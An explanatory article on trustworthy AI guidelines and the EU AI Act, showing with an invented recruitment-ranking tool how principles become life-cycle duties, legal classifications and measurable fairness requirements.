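# Trustworthy AI guidelines: what they require at each stage of design, deployment and use, and how they are checked

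## What trustworthy AI guidelines are and how they divide a system's life into stages

Trustworthy AI guidelines set out what people should do, and sometimes must do, when they design, build, sell, buy or run an artificial intelligence system. Some are a page of values on a company's website, while others are laws backed by fines. They respond to much the same concerns everywhere. A system may be wrong, unsafe or unfair, it may leak personal data, and there may be nobody who can explain what it did or who will take responsibility for it.

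The term "AI system" has a fairly settled meaning because American and European texts both build on wording from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it as any machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect the world around it. This includes chatbots and programs that sort job applications.

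### Four kinds of document

The word "guideline" covers documents of four kinds, which differ in who issues them and in what happens to somebody who ignores them.

Many kinds of organizations publish statements of principle, including companies, ministries, professional societies and international bodies. A principle is a general value that a system should respect, such as fairness or transparency, with no test attached. An organization that ignores one usually risks only embarrassment. The OECD's Recommendation is an example of such a statement. Governments that adhere to it have made a political commitment to promote its five principles, but no court will enforce them against a company.

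Management frameworks describe how an organisation should arrange the work of finding and reducing risks. A prominent one is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement and standards. The framework is voluntary, and NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. An organisation that ignores it faces no penalty unless a customer contract or a statute requires its use.

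Technical standards are narrower and more exact. Committees of experts draft them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and a company that ignores one may lose a certificate or a sale. European law gives extra weight to "harmonised standards", which are European standards that the EU has cited in its Official Journal. If a product follows one, the authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, which is called a presumption of conformity. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but then it has to show by other means that it complies with the law.

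Laws come from legislatures, and breaking one can bring a fine, a lawsuit or an order to withdraw the system. The most detailed example is the EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), which places its most extensive duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The OECD lists human rights, data protection, consumer protection, intellectual property and competition among the areas of existing law that apply to AI. Many countries also banned discriminatory hiring long before employers began to automate hiring.

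These documents draw on one another. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system from the OECD and took its definition of reliability from an international technical specification. The AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to standards bodies. So the same sentence can appear in several documents with quite different legal force.

### From principles to law

Statements of principle came first. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them released after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, so any agreement among the documents was mostly among rich countries.

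Jobin and colleagues sorted the contents of the 84 documents under eleven headings, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in 13 and solidarity in six.

The counts are better evidence that the guidelines use the same terms than that they make the same demands. The heading "justice and fairness" covers non-discrimination, accessibility, diversity and redress, so two documents can both count towards the 68 without sharing a single concrete demand. Transparency was similarly broad. Some issuers wanted developers to disclose source code, others the system's limitations, and others the investments behind it. Critics have long complained that principles this broad give engineers little practical guidance. Jobin and colleagues also noted that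 proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

The European Commission wanted something closer to practice. It appointed a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose 52 members came from technology companies, non-governmental organisations and academia, according to CSER, a Cambridge research centre with a co-founder in the group. The experts published their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. An online summary, *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI by High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the path of its three chapters from the abstract to the concrete: first ethical principles grounded in fundamental rights, then seven "key requirements" for a system's whole life, and finally a list of questions for checking them. The seven are:

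- Human agency and oversight: people can make their own informed decisions, and someone can step in when the system goes wrong.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system gives accurate results, withstands attack and has a fallback when it fails.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data, looks after data quality and controls who has access.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can trace and understand how it reached a result.
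- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system treats people without unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it.
- Societal and environmental well-being: its makers take account of effects on society, democracy and the environment.
- Accountability: somebody answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people it has harmed can get redress.

These are requirements only in a loose sense. In stricter usage, a requirement is specific enough that a system or an organisation either meets it or misses it. If it rests on a measurement, it also needs a threshold, the value at which it counts as met. "Societal and environmental well-being" has to be worked out in much more detail before anyone can tell whether a system has met it.

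The expert group began that work itself with a list of questions. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* describes a list meant primarily for developers and deployers, which the Commission would pilot in summer 2019 and the experts would review in early 2020. The final version came out in July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). An organisation answers questions about its own system under each of the seven headings. There is no pass mark and no outsider checks the answers, so the reliability of the result depends on how honestly the organisation answers.

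The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In the preamble, the legislators called the seven requirements "non-binding ethical principles", which is a more accurate name. The Act turned several of them into legal duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, data governance, transparency, and accuracy and robustness. It covers others only in part. For high-risk systems, environmental well-being is largely left to voluntary codes of conduct, and fairness is addressed mostly through duties to look for bias in the data.

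### The stages of a system's life

An instruction such as "avoid unfair bias" means different things to someone choosing training data and someone reading the system's output. For this reason, many guidelines divide a system's life cycle into stages. The OECD names seven: plan and design; collect and process data; build a model or adapt an existing one; test, evaluate, verify and validate; make available for use or deploy; operate and monitor; and retire or decommission. The 2019 version of its Recommendation nested some stages inside others. A report by the OECD (2024) to its governing Council proposed listing all the stages at one level, and the 2024 revision does so, with retirement as a separate stage.

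The stages don't always happen in order. A company that retrains its model goes back to collecting data and testing while the old version is still running, and it may decide to retire a system at any point while people are using it.

Different organisations often do the work at different stages, and the AI Act calls the two main types of organisation providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions another firm to develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. Someone who uses a chatbot at home to plan a holiday is neither a provider nor a deployer.

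This example and its figures are invented. A firm receives 10,000 job applications a year, 6,000 from people in group A and 4,000 from group B. The groups might be men and women, or applicants under and over forty. The firm wants a model to score and rank all the applications, and its recruiters will read from the top of the list. They will probably never reach the application ranked 9,000th, so the ranking is in effect the decision for that applicant.

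If the firm buys the ranking system from a software vendor that sells it under its own brand, the vendor is the provider and the firm is the deployer. If the firm builds the system itself and uses it under its own name, the firm is both. The applicants are neither, but the OECD would call them stakeholders, a term that includes people a system affects even if they have no part in making or running it.

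At each stage somebody has to settle a main question and write the answer down. The names of the documents vary between guidelines, but the division of labour generally looks like this:

| Stage | Main question | Who answers it | Document that results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan and design | What is the system for, whom could it harm, and should anyone build it? | Provider and intended deployer, after hearing from people it will affect | Impact assessment; record of the decision to go ahead or stop |
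| Collect and process data | Do the data suit the purpose and the people whom the system will judge? | Provider | Record of sources, gaps and cleaning steps |
| Build or adapt the model | Which design choices did the developers make, and why? | Provider | Design record |
| Test, evaluate, verify and validate | Does the system meet its requirements at the chosen thresholds? | Testers, preferably not the people who built it | Test report |
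| Make available or deploy | Is it good enough to release, and will users know its limits? | Provider for the release, deployer for its own use | Technical documentation, instructions for use, signed approval |
| Operate and monitor | Does it still work, and for whom is it failing? | Deployer day to day, provider across all its customers | Logs, monitoring reports, incident reports |
| Retire or decommission | When should it stop, and what happens to its data and to the work that relied on it? | Provider and deployer | Retirement plan and record |

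An impact assessment, in the first row, is a document written before a system is used that describes whom the system could affect, how, and what its makers or users will do about it. The preference for separate testers follows NIST, which considers it best practice for the people who verify and validate a model to be separate from those who build and use it.

This paperwork is useful because the provider and the deployer each know things the other does not. NIST notes that a developer often has no information about how customers may use its system, and that a deployer may not recognise that its particular use carries risks the developer never considered. In the invented case, the vendor knows what data it trained the model on, but only the firm knows that its recruiters stop reading after the first few hundred names.

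### Four functions that recur at every stage

NIST uses a life cycle that it adapted from the OECD's work, but it does not organise its instructions by stage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

- Govern: set the policies, assign the responsibilities, train the staff and keep an inventory of the organisation's AI systems.
- Map: establish the context, which means the system's purpose, its users, the law that applies, the people it could affect, and how likely and how large the effects are.
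- Measure: choose metrics, test the system against them, and write down which risks nobody can measure.
- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, then reduce them, accept them or withdraw the system.

NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories. Subcategory Measure 2.11, for instance, is about evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results.

The OECD's stages follow the order of time because they describe what is happening to the system, which can't have test results before it has a model. NIST's functions describe what the people responsible for the system do about risk, and they have to repeat this work whenever the facts change. NIST notes that a measurement early in the life cycle may give a different result from a later one, and laboratory results may differ from what happens in real use. The Govern function differs somewhat from the other three because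 it belongs to the whole organisation and applies throughout all of them.

While it is still planning, the invented firm maps by asking what the recruiters will do with the ranking and which applicants might lose by it. NIST expects this work to support a first decision on whether to go ahead. At the data stage, the firm or its vendor measures how many past applications came from group B, and manages a shortage by finding more data or by using the model for fewer kinds of job. A year after release, the firm starts hiring for a kind of job that the training data never covered. It must then map, measure and manage again because the context has changed, even though the system is the same.

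NIST expects most users to begin with the govern function and then move to map, but they may perform the functions in any order, and NIST states that the actions under them are not a checklist. Organisations may also apply only some of the categories. This flexibility lets both small and large companies use the framework, but a buyer learns little from a vendor's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" unless the vendor also says which parts it applied and what level of risk it decided to accept.

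NIST released version 1.0 of its *AI Risk Management Framework* on 26 January 2023 and has not replaced it, but according to the framework's web page it "is being revised". NIST added a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note for a further profile on critical infrastructure in April 2026. Part of the revision is already known, because the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a note above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Govern 3 covers workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, so it will presumably change or go. The instruction does not mention fairness or bias, which Measure 2.11 covers and which matter most for the hiring case.

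An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", though Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?* that existing legal definitions stay as they are for now. The agency's topic page is now called *Super intelligence* but still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

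## Finding out which rules apply and who must meet them

An organisation can ignore NIST's framework, but it cannot opt out of the EU AI Act. To find out what the Act requires, it can work through six questions in this order:

1. Is the product an AI system, and does the Act reach the people who make or use it?
2. What is the system's intended purpose?
3. Does the Act prohibit the practice?
4. Is the system high-risk?
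5. Who is the provider and who is the deployer?
6. From what date do the duties bind?

In July 2026, the EU amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which changed some of the answers about which rules apply and who must meet them. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, marks the additions and deletions. Suppose that the firm in the invented hiring case is based in the EU and buys its ranking tool from a software vendor.

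### Scope and intended purpose

Under the Act's definition, as under the OECD's, an AI system must infer how to produce its output. According to the Act's preamble, software that only carries out rules written entirely by people is not an AI system. A program that rejects every application without a driving licence number is therefore outside the Act, even if the rule is unfair. The invented vendor's tool learned from past applications how to score new ones, so it is an AI system.

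The Act covers providers who sell in the EU, wherever they are based, and deployers located there. It also covers providers and deployers elsewhere if people use the system's output in the EU. For example, it would probably cover a company in Toronto that uses an AI system to rank applicants for its Lisbon office. It does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, or systems that researchers develop and use solely for science.

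A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider has in mind for it, as described in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so a provider's marketing can change the legal class of its product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) count high-risk uses as part of a product's intended purpose if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or sales pitch promote the use it disclaims. For example, a "document assistant" that the provider demonstrates by sorting CVs is a recruitment tool, even if the terms exclude recruitment.

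The Commission was supposed to publish these guidelines by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The guidelines help predict what regulators will think, but they are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

### Prohibited practices

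The European Commission's *AI Act* overview counts nine prohibited practices. Eight have been illegal since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting from a person's profile alone that they will commit a crime
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons
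- using biometric data to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation
- real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, with narrow exceptions

The July 2026 amendments added a ninth prohibition, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks this rule if it designed the system for that purpose, or if such output is foreseeable and easy to reproduce and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for that purpose.

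Ranking job applications is not on the list of banned practices. But if the firm used an extra module from the vendor to infer applicants' emotions from video interviews, it would probably violate the ban on inferring emotions at work. Human oversight or better documentation would not make that use legal.

### The two routes to high-risk status

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, or because the Act lists its use.

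The product route has two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Those laws must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The July 2026 amendments narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The old definition covered any component with a safety function, a term it left undefined, and any component whose failure would endanger people or property. Lawmakers feared that this would cover too many components. Under the new text, a component has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. Systems that serve only convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control do not count.

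However, a system is still a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, lift software that predicts where people will be waiting and sends the car there early is a convenience, not a safety component, unless a fault in it could make the car move with its doors open. A manufacturer therefore has to study how its software could fail as well as what it is for.

The amendments also largely removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

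The other route is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas:

- biometrics
- critical infrastructure
- education
- employment
- essential services, such as benefits and credit
- law enforcement
- migration and border control
- justice and democratic processes

Within these areas, only the specific uses on the list are high-risk. Point 4(a) lists recruitment and selection, and the Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example. The invented tool clearly falls under this point.

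In its draft, the European Commission says that human involvement does not change a system's purpose and so does not affect whether Annex III covers it. This applies even if the firm's recruiters make the final decision. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so such oversight can hardly also exempt a system from that category.

There is an exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence decisions. A system has to meet at least one of four conditions, which might look like this in recruitment:

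| Condition | Possible example in recruitment |
|---|---|
| It performs a narrow procedural task | Software that finds duplicate applications |
| It improves the result of work that a person has already completed | Software that corrects the grammar of a recruiter's finished notes |
| It detects patterns or departures from patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review | Software that flags a recruiter whose past scores differ sharply from colleagues' scores |
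| It performs a task that prepares for an assessment | Software that translates applications before a recruiter reads them |

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exemption does not apply to it. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting how well they will perform at work. The invented tool scores each applicant's likely performance from personal data, so it cannot be exempt.

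Splitting the tool into parts would not help either, because the Commission would judge them as one system even if one module extracted facts from CVs, another scored them and a third sorted the scores. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note for employers, similarly says that a system that materially influences a decision about someone's career is probably high-risk, while a purely logistical one probably is not.

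Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption. They must write down their reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, and authorities may ask to see that reasoning. The July 2026 amendments shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. Nobody has to approve the provider's decision in advance, so a wrongly claimed exemption could go unnoticed for some time.

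### Who is the provider, and how a deployer becomes one

As the provider, the hypothetical vendor must make sure the system meets the Act's technical requirements, run a quality management system and register the tool. It must also carry out a conformity assessment before release to show that the system complies. If the vendor is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there, and any importer must check the vendor's paperwork.

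The firm's duties as deployer are lighter. It must follow the instructions for use, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and monitor how the system works. It must also keep the logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using the system on them. As an ordinary private employer, it does not have to carry out the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. That duty falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit and insurance systems.

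These roles can change. Under Article 25, a deployer, importer, distributor or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- **Rebranding:** it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract may allocate the duties differently.
- **Substantial modification:** it changes a high-risk system in a way that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance or alter its intended purpose, and the system must remain high-risk.
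- **Changed purpose:** it puts a system that was not high-risk to a use that is.

The last of these is the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a recruitment firm starts using a general office chatbot to rank applicants, although the chatbot's provider never intended it for hiring. The firm has changed the system's purpose and could become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system, even if it wrote no code.

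The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but it normally has to help the new one. It must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. However, a provider does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If the chatbot's maker had specified this, the firm would have all of a provider's duties but hardly any of the information it needed to meet them.

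### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 is known, moved the dates for high-risk systems. The regulation bears the date 8 July 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption, but the regulation itself records Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The timetable is now:

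| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including staff training on AI; the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The prohibition on sexual images made without consent and child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 |
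| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems that are regulated products or their safety components |

On 2 August 2026, authorities began enforcing the rules that already apply, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Few of the Act's requirements apply to the invented firm yet. It must respect the prohibitions and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. This training duty used to be stricter. Employers had to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy as far as they could, but now they need not guarantee any particular level. Existing law on data protection and discrimination continues to apply in full, so the firm still has obligations to meet before December 2027.

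Even after December 2027, if a high-risk system was on the market before its duties began, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The exemption covers a type and model of system rather than each copy, so if the vendor lawfully sells one copy of the ranking tool in 2026, it can still sell the same design in 2029 without a conformity assessment. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

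This gives vendors a reason to release a product early and then avoid changing it. That may matter less for hiring tools, because jobs and applicants change and a vendor will probably want to retrain its model. But a buyer in 2028 should still ask when the design first went on sale, since two similar products could be subject to quite different rules.

Lawmakers gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards for providers were late, and countries were late in setting up the national authorities meant to supervise those providers. The European Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 under these conditions would have raised the cost of compliance without good reason.

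Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, finds the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. Raposo objects that the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and that a later deadline leaves those requirements in place. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports the opposite objection from digital-rights groups, who think the EU's wider deregulation drive goes too far, while industry finds it too slow.

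Calling the amendments "cosmetic" seems unfair overall, since they gave machinery makers a different regime and added a substantive prohibition. But Raposo is mostly right about the hiring tool. Recruitment is still on the list, the main requirements are much the same, and the vendor has sixteen more months to meet them. Whether that time helps depends on whether the standards and authorities are ready, and the new dates are fixed even if they aren't.

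### If the firm retrains the tool

In a variation on the invented case, the vendor first releases the tool in 2028, with a conformity assessment. The firm buys it, finds that it ranks engineers badly, and retrains it on its own past applications and hiring decisions.

The tool is still a high-risk AI system intended for recruitment, but its provider may change. If the vendor expected customers to retrain the tool and its conformity assessment covered such retraining, the firm remains only a deployer. If not, the firm has to work out whether the retraining affects compliance. It probably does, because the Act sets requirements for training data and accuracy, and the vendor's evidence on both is about a model the firm no longer uses.

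The duties then move as follows:

| Duty | Firm uses the tool as supplied | Firm makes a substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks, check training data and write technical documentation | Vendor | Firm, with the vendor's help |
| Carry out the conformity assessment and register the system | Vendor | Firm, before it uses the retrained version |
| Run a quality management system | Vendor | Firm |
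| Monitor performance after release | Vendor across its customers; firm for its own use | Firm in both roles |
| Oversee the system day to day | Firm | Firm |
| Tell applicants about the system | Firm | Firm |

The vendor remains the provider of the unmodified tool for its other customers, and it must also cooperate with the firm. The exception for providers who forbid high-risk use does not apply, because the vendor sold the tool as a high-risk system.

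The boundary is still unclear for smaller changes, such as adjusting how much weight the tool gives to experience. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, a firm that wants to retrain a tool would do well to ask the vendor in writing which changes its assessment covered, to avoid unexpectedly becoming a provider.

Retraining can have harsher consequences for the firm if the tool went on sale before December 2027. Such a tool is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly. The Act's preamble treats a significant design change as roughly equivalent to a substantial modification, so retraining could both end the exemption for the firm's version and make the firm its provider.

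### Due diligence and other voluntary starting points

The AI Act's requirements depend on the system and its purpose. The OECD's voluntary due diligence guidance for AI, published in February 2026, focuses instead on a company and the harm it might be involved in. Due diligence here means looking for such harm in the company's own work and business relationships, and dealing with it.

It sorts enterprises into three groups: those that supply inputs for AI, such as data; those that take part in developing and operating AI systems; and those that use AI systems in their business. The invented vendor is a developer, the hiring firm is a user, and a company that sells the vendor its training data would be a supplier. The AI Act has fewer provisions on such a supplier, which is neither provider nor deployer, although the vendor must have a written agreement with suppliers whose components or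 services go into its high-risk system.

All three groups follow the same six steps:

1. Build responsible conduct into policies and management systems.
2. Identify and assess actual and possible harms.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce them.
4. Track whether the measures work.
5. Communicate what the company has done.
6. Provide a remedy, or help others provide one, where the company has caused or contributed to harm.

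The hiring firm might start its search for harm with the vendor's data supplier, long before anyone scores an application. It would finish by offering a remedy, such as a fresh review, to applicants whom the tool had ranked too low.

Civil society groups complain that the guidance leaves out many harms. This matters most at the second step, because a company that treats the harms in the guidance as a complete list will not look for others. A company can reduce the problem by asking applicants and workers what they fear from the system, but a voluntary process does not require it to.

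A voluntary framework is the better place to start when few legal duties apply to a system, or when nobody yet knows which law will apply. For example, the AI Act imposes few duties for software that forecasts how many applications the firm will receive next month, but a bad forecast can still leave recruiters overwhelmed. A company that operates in ten countries may also prefer to run one process based on NIST or OECD guidance and add each country's legal duties. A voluntary framework also suits a team that has not decided what its system is for, because the team cannot classify the system under the Act until it does.

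Starting with the law makes more sense for a vendor that plans to launch a hiring tool in the EU in 2028. Even if the vendor carefully completes all six OECD steps, it cannot lawfully sell the tool there without a conformity assessment.

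## Turning a principle into a requirement that can be checked

A vendor cannot carry out a conformity assessment against "the tool must be fair", because two testers could disagree about whether the same tool is fair and each be right by their own definition. To make the principle checkable, someone has to specify the harm to avoid, the requirement, the measurement, the threshold and the evidence, and name an owner.

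### The chain in the hiring case

Suppose recruiters at the invented firm read only the first 500 of the 10,000 ranked applications. The table gives a weak and a better version of each link.

| Link | Weak version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | "Our AI is ethical" | The tool must be fair to applicants |
| Harm | "Bias" | Qualified people in group B land so far down the list that no recruiter reads their applications |
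| Requirement | "The tool shall avoid unfair bias" | A qualified applicant from group B must be about as likely to reach the top 500 as a qualified applicant from group A |
| Measurement | "The vendor reviews the tool for bias" | Run the tool on last year's 10,000 applications. Two recruiters, who see neither scores nor groups, judge a random 2,000 of them against the job's written criteria. Compare how often qualified people in each group reach the top 500 |
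| Threshold | "No significant bias" | The lower share is at least 80% of the higher share, a figure the firm fixes before the test |
| Evidence | A slide from the vendor's sales team | A dated report with the tool's version, the data, the counts and the testers' names, so that someone else can repeat the test |
| Owner | "The AI ethics committee" | The head of recruitment, who has the power to switch the tool off |

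Suppose the sample contains 1,200 people from group A and 800 from group B, and the recruiters judge 480 and 320 of them qualified, respectively. The tool placed 70 of the 480 and 30 of the 320 in the top 500. Those shares are 14.6% and 9.4%, and the lower is 64% of the higher, so the tool fails and the head of recruitment has to keep it switched off. (This calculation is similar to the impact ratio, which compares the selection rates of whole groups, qualified or not.) The same tool would probably pass the weak version of the requirement, because the vendor did review it and nobody had decided how much bias was significant.

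The better version takes more time. At five minutes an application, the two recruiters will spend about 330 hours reading. The result also depends partly on chance, since only 100 people in the sample reached the top 500. If five more of them had come from group B and five fewer from group A, the figure would have been 81% and the tool would have passed. The firm should therefore decide what it will do about a near miss before the test, because afterwards everyone will know which decision they prefer.

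Naming the harm requires most of the moral judgement. If the job's written criteria demand ten years of unbroken employment, many parents and carers do not count as qualified, so the tool can pass this test while excluding them. A blind applicant who cannot complete the online form suffers a different harm, which comparing rankings will not reveal. One principle usually needs several chains, and a careful team also records the harms it considered but chose not to address.

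### Three methods for building the chain

The method that takes the least effort is a question list such as ALTAI, the European expert group's self-assessment. Its fairness questions include whether the team has a procedure for avoiding bias and whether it considered the diversity of the people in its data. A team can get through the list in a few meetings and will probably discover something it forgot, because the questions are good at prompting people to think of harms. But the list has no pass mark, so a team can answer "yes, we considered diversity" after a five-minute conversation. The team still has to work out for itself most of the steps between the principle and a requirement that can be checked.

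IEEE 7000, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021, starts from the people a system affects. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. The team describes how the system will operate and lists everyone it could affect.
2. It asks those people, or their representatives, what good and harm would follow if the system came into wide use, what it would do to people's character, and which duties it might breach.
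3. It groups the answers into values and ranks them, and senior managers endorse the ranking.
4. From each important value it derives "ethical value requirements", and from those the technical and organisational requirements that engineers can build.
5. It keeps a register, so that a reader can trace a feature back to the value behind it.

In the hiring case, talking to applicants could lead the team to a requirement that a question list is unlikely to produce. An older applicant might say, "I just want a person to read my letter," which the team could record as the value of being treated as an individual. The ethical value requirement might then be that every applicant has some chance of a human reader, and the system requirement that each recruiter's daily list includes ten applications drawn at random from those ranked below 500.

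This method takes weeks of interviews and workshops, and somebody trained to run them. The result depends heavily on who attends and who does the ranking. Managers who put speed above individual treatment can follow every step and still produce a system that the applicants would hate. In *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems*, Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2023) relay a similar warning that, in a related method called Design for Values, designers' personal views can influence how they translate a value into a norm.

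Indicator schemes grade a system. The best known is the framework that the AI Ethics Impact Group published in 2020. It breaks each value down into criteria, each criterion into indicators, and each indicator into observables, which are facts that an assessor can look up. For the hiring tool, the value might be justice and the criterion equal treatment in the ranking. The indicator could be whether anyone has compared how qualified applicants from each group fare. An assessor might give an A if an independent tester makes this comparison before every release, a middling grade if the vendor made it once, and a G if nobody has. The grades combine into a label similar to the energy label on a new fridge.

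Of the three methods, only a label makes it easy to compare vendors. Most of the effort comes at the start, when experts have to agree on a scale for each kind of system; grading after that takes fairly little. The weakness of a label is that it adds up weighted grades, so excellent paperwork can make up for a poor result. Choosing the weights is also a moral decision, and the buyer never sees it. A buyer can limit the effect of both by demanding a minimum grade on each indicator that matters.

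Ronanki and colleagues think that all such frameworks neglect requirements engineering, the practice of asking people what they need, writing it down as a specification and checking the specification with them. Their evidence is thin, because they kept only four literature reviews from 17,285 search results and did not test whether more requirements engineering leads to better systems. Their advice is still sensible. A small firm could use ALTAI to look for gaps, interview applicants about the two or three worst harms, and use grades only if it has several vendors to choose from.

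### Process and outcome

"Examine the training data for bias" is a process requirement, which sets what people must do, whereas the 80% figure in the table is an outcome requirement, which sets what the system must achieve, and a system can meet either one without meeting the other.

Suppose one vendor held workshops, examined its data, kept a register and appointed an owner, but its tool scores only 64%. It passes on process and fails on outcome. A second vendor, a pair of developers, wrote nothing down but built a tool that scores 95%, so it gets the opposite results. The firm's applicants would be better off with the second tool this year. Next year is less certain, because nobody knows why the tool works, and the developers could ruin it without noticing when they next retrain it.

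Rule-makers like process requirements because the same text can apply to a hiring tool and a surgical robot, and because an inspector can check compliance before the system has harmed anyone. Process requirements can also address harms that nobody knows how to measure. However, a vendor may produce the required documents and change nothing else. Outcome requirements are harder to satisfy with documents alone, but they cover only what somebody chose to measure, and vendors can game them. A vendor that knows about the 80% threshold could lift just enough group B applicants to rank 499, where a tired recruiter may spend only ten seconds on each.

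The AI Act mainly requires providers to carry out certain work and keep records of it. It also requires certain results, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but sets no numbers for them.

### Who decides what "appropriate" means

Under the Act, training data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative". The Act does not set threshold values for testing, so providers must define metrics and thresholds "appropriate" to the system's purpose and then test against them.

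A fixed percentage in the Act would not suit every dataset, because how much a model learns about a group also depends on the number of examples. Suppose group B makes up 40% of the firm's applicants but only 20% of the past applications in the vendor's training data. If the vendor has 50,000 past applications, 10,000 come from group B, which may be plenty. If it has 500, only 100 do, and the model will learn very little about group B.

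The provider is therefore the first to interpret the open-ended terms, and it has an interest in reading them leniently. A harmonised standard can narrow its choice, and the Commission can add guidelines or, if the standards fail, write "common specifications". A national authority may later decide that the provider's interpretation was wrong, and the courts make the final decision. But a court ruling could take years, so in practice most providers will rely on the standards, if there are any.

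### How Europe makes a harmonised standard

The European Commission issues the order for a harmonised standard, but private organisations write it. For AI these are CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are the national ones. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described most of the procedure:

1. The Commission sends a formal request. It did this for AI in 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced the request in 2025.
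2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, known as JTC 21, writes the drafts. Seven Commission officials attend as observers who advise on the law but neither vote nor draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC open each draft to public comment.
4. They adopt the finished standard and offer it to the Commission.
5. The Commission checks it against the Act and the request.
6. If satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal, and from then on it gives a presumption of conformity.
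7. A member state or the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

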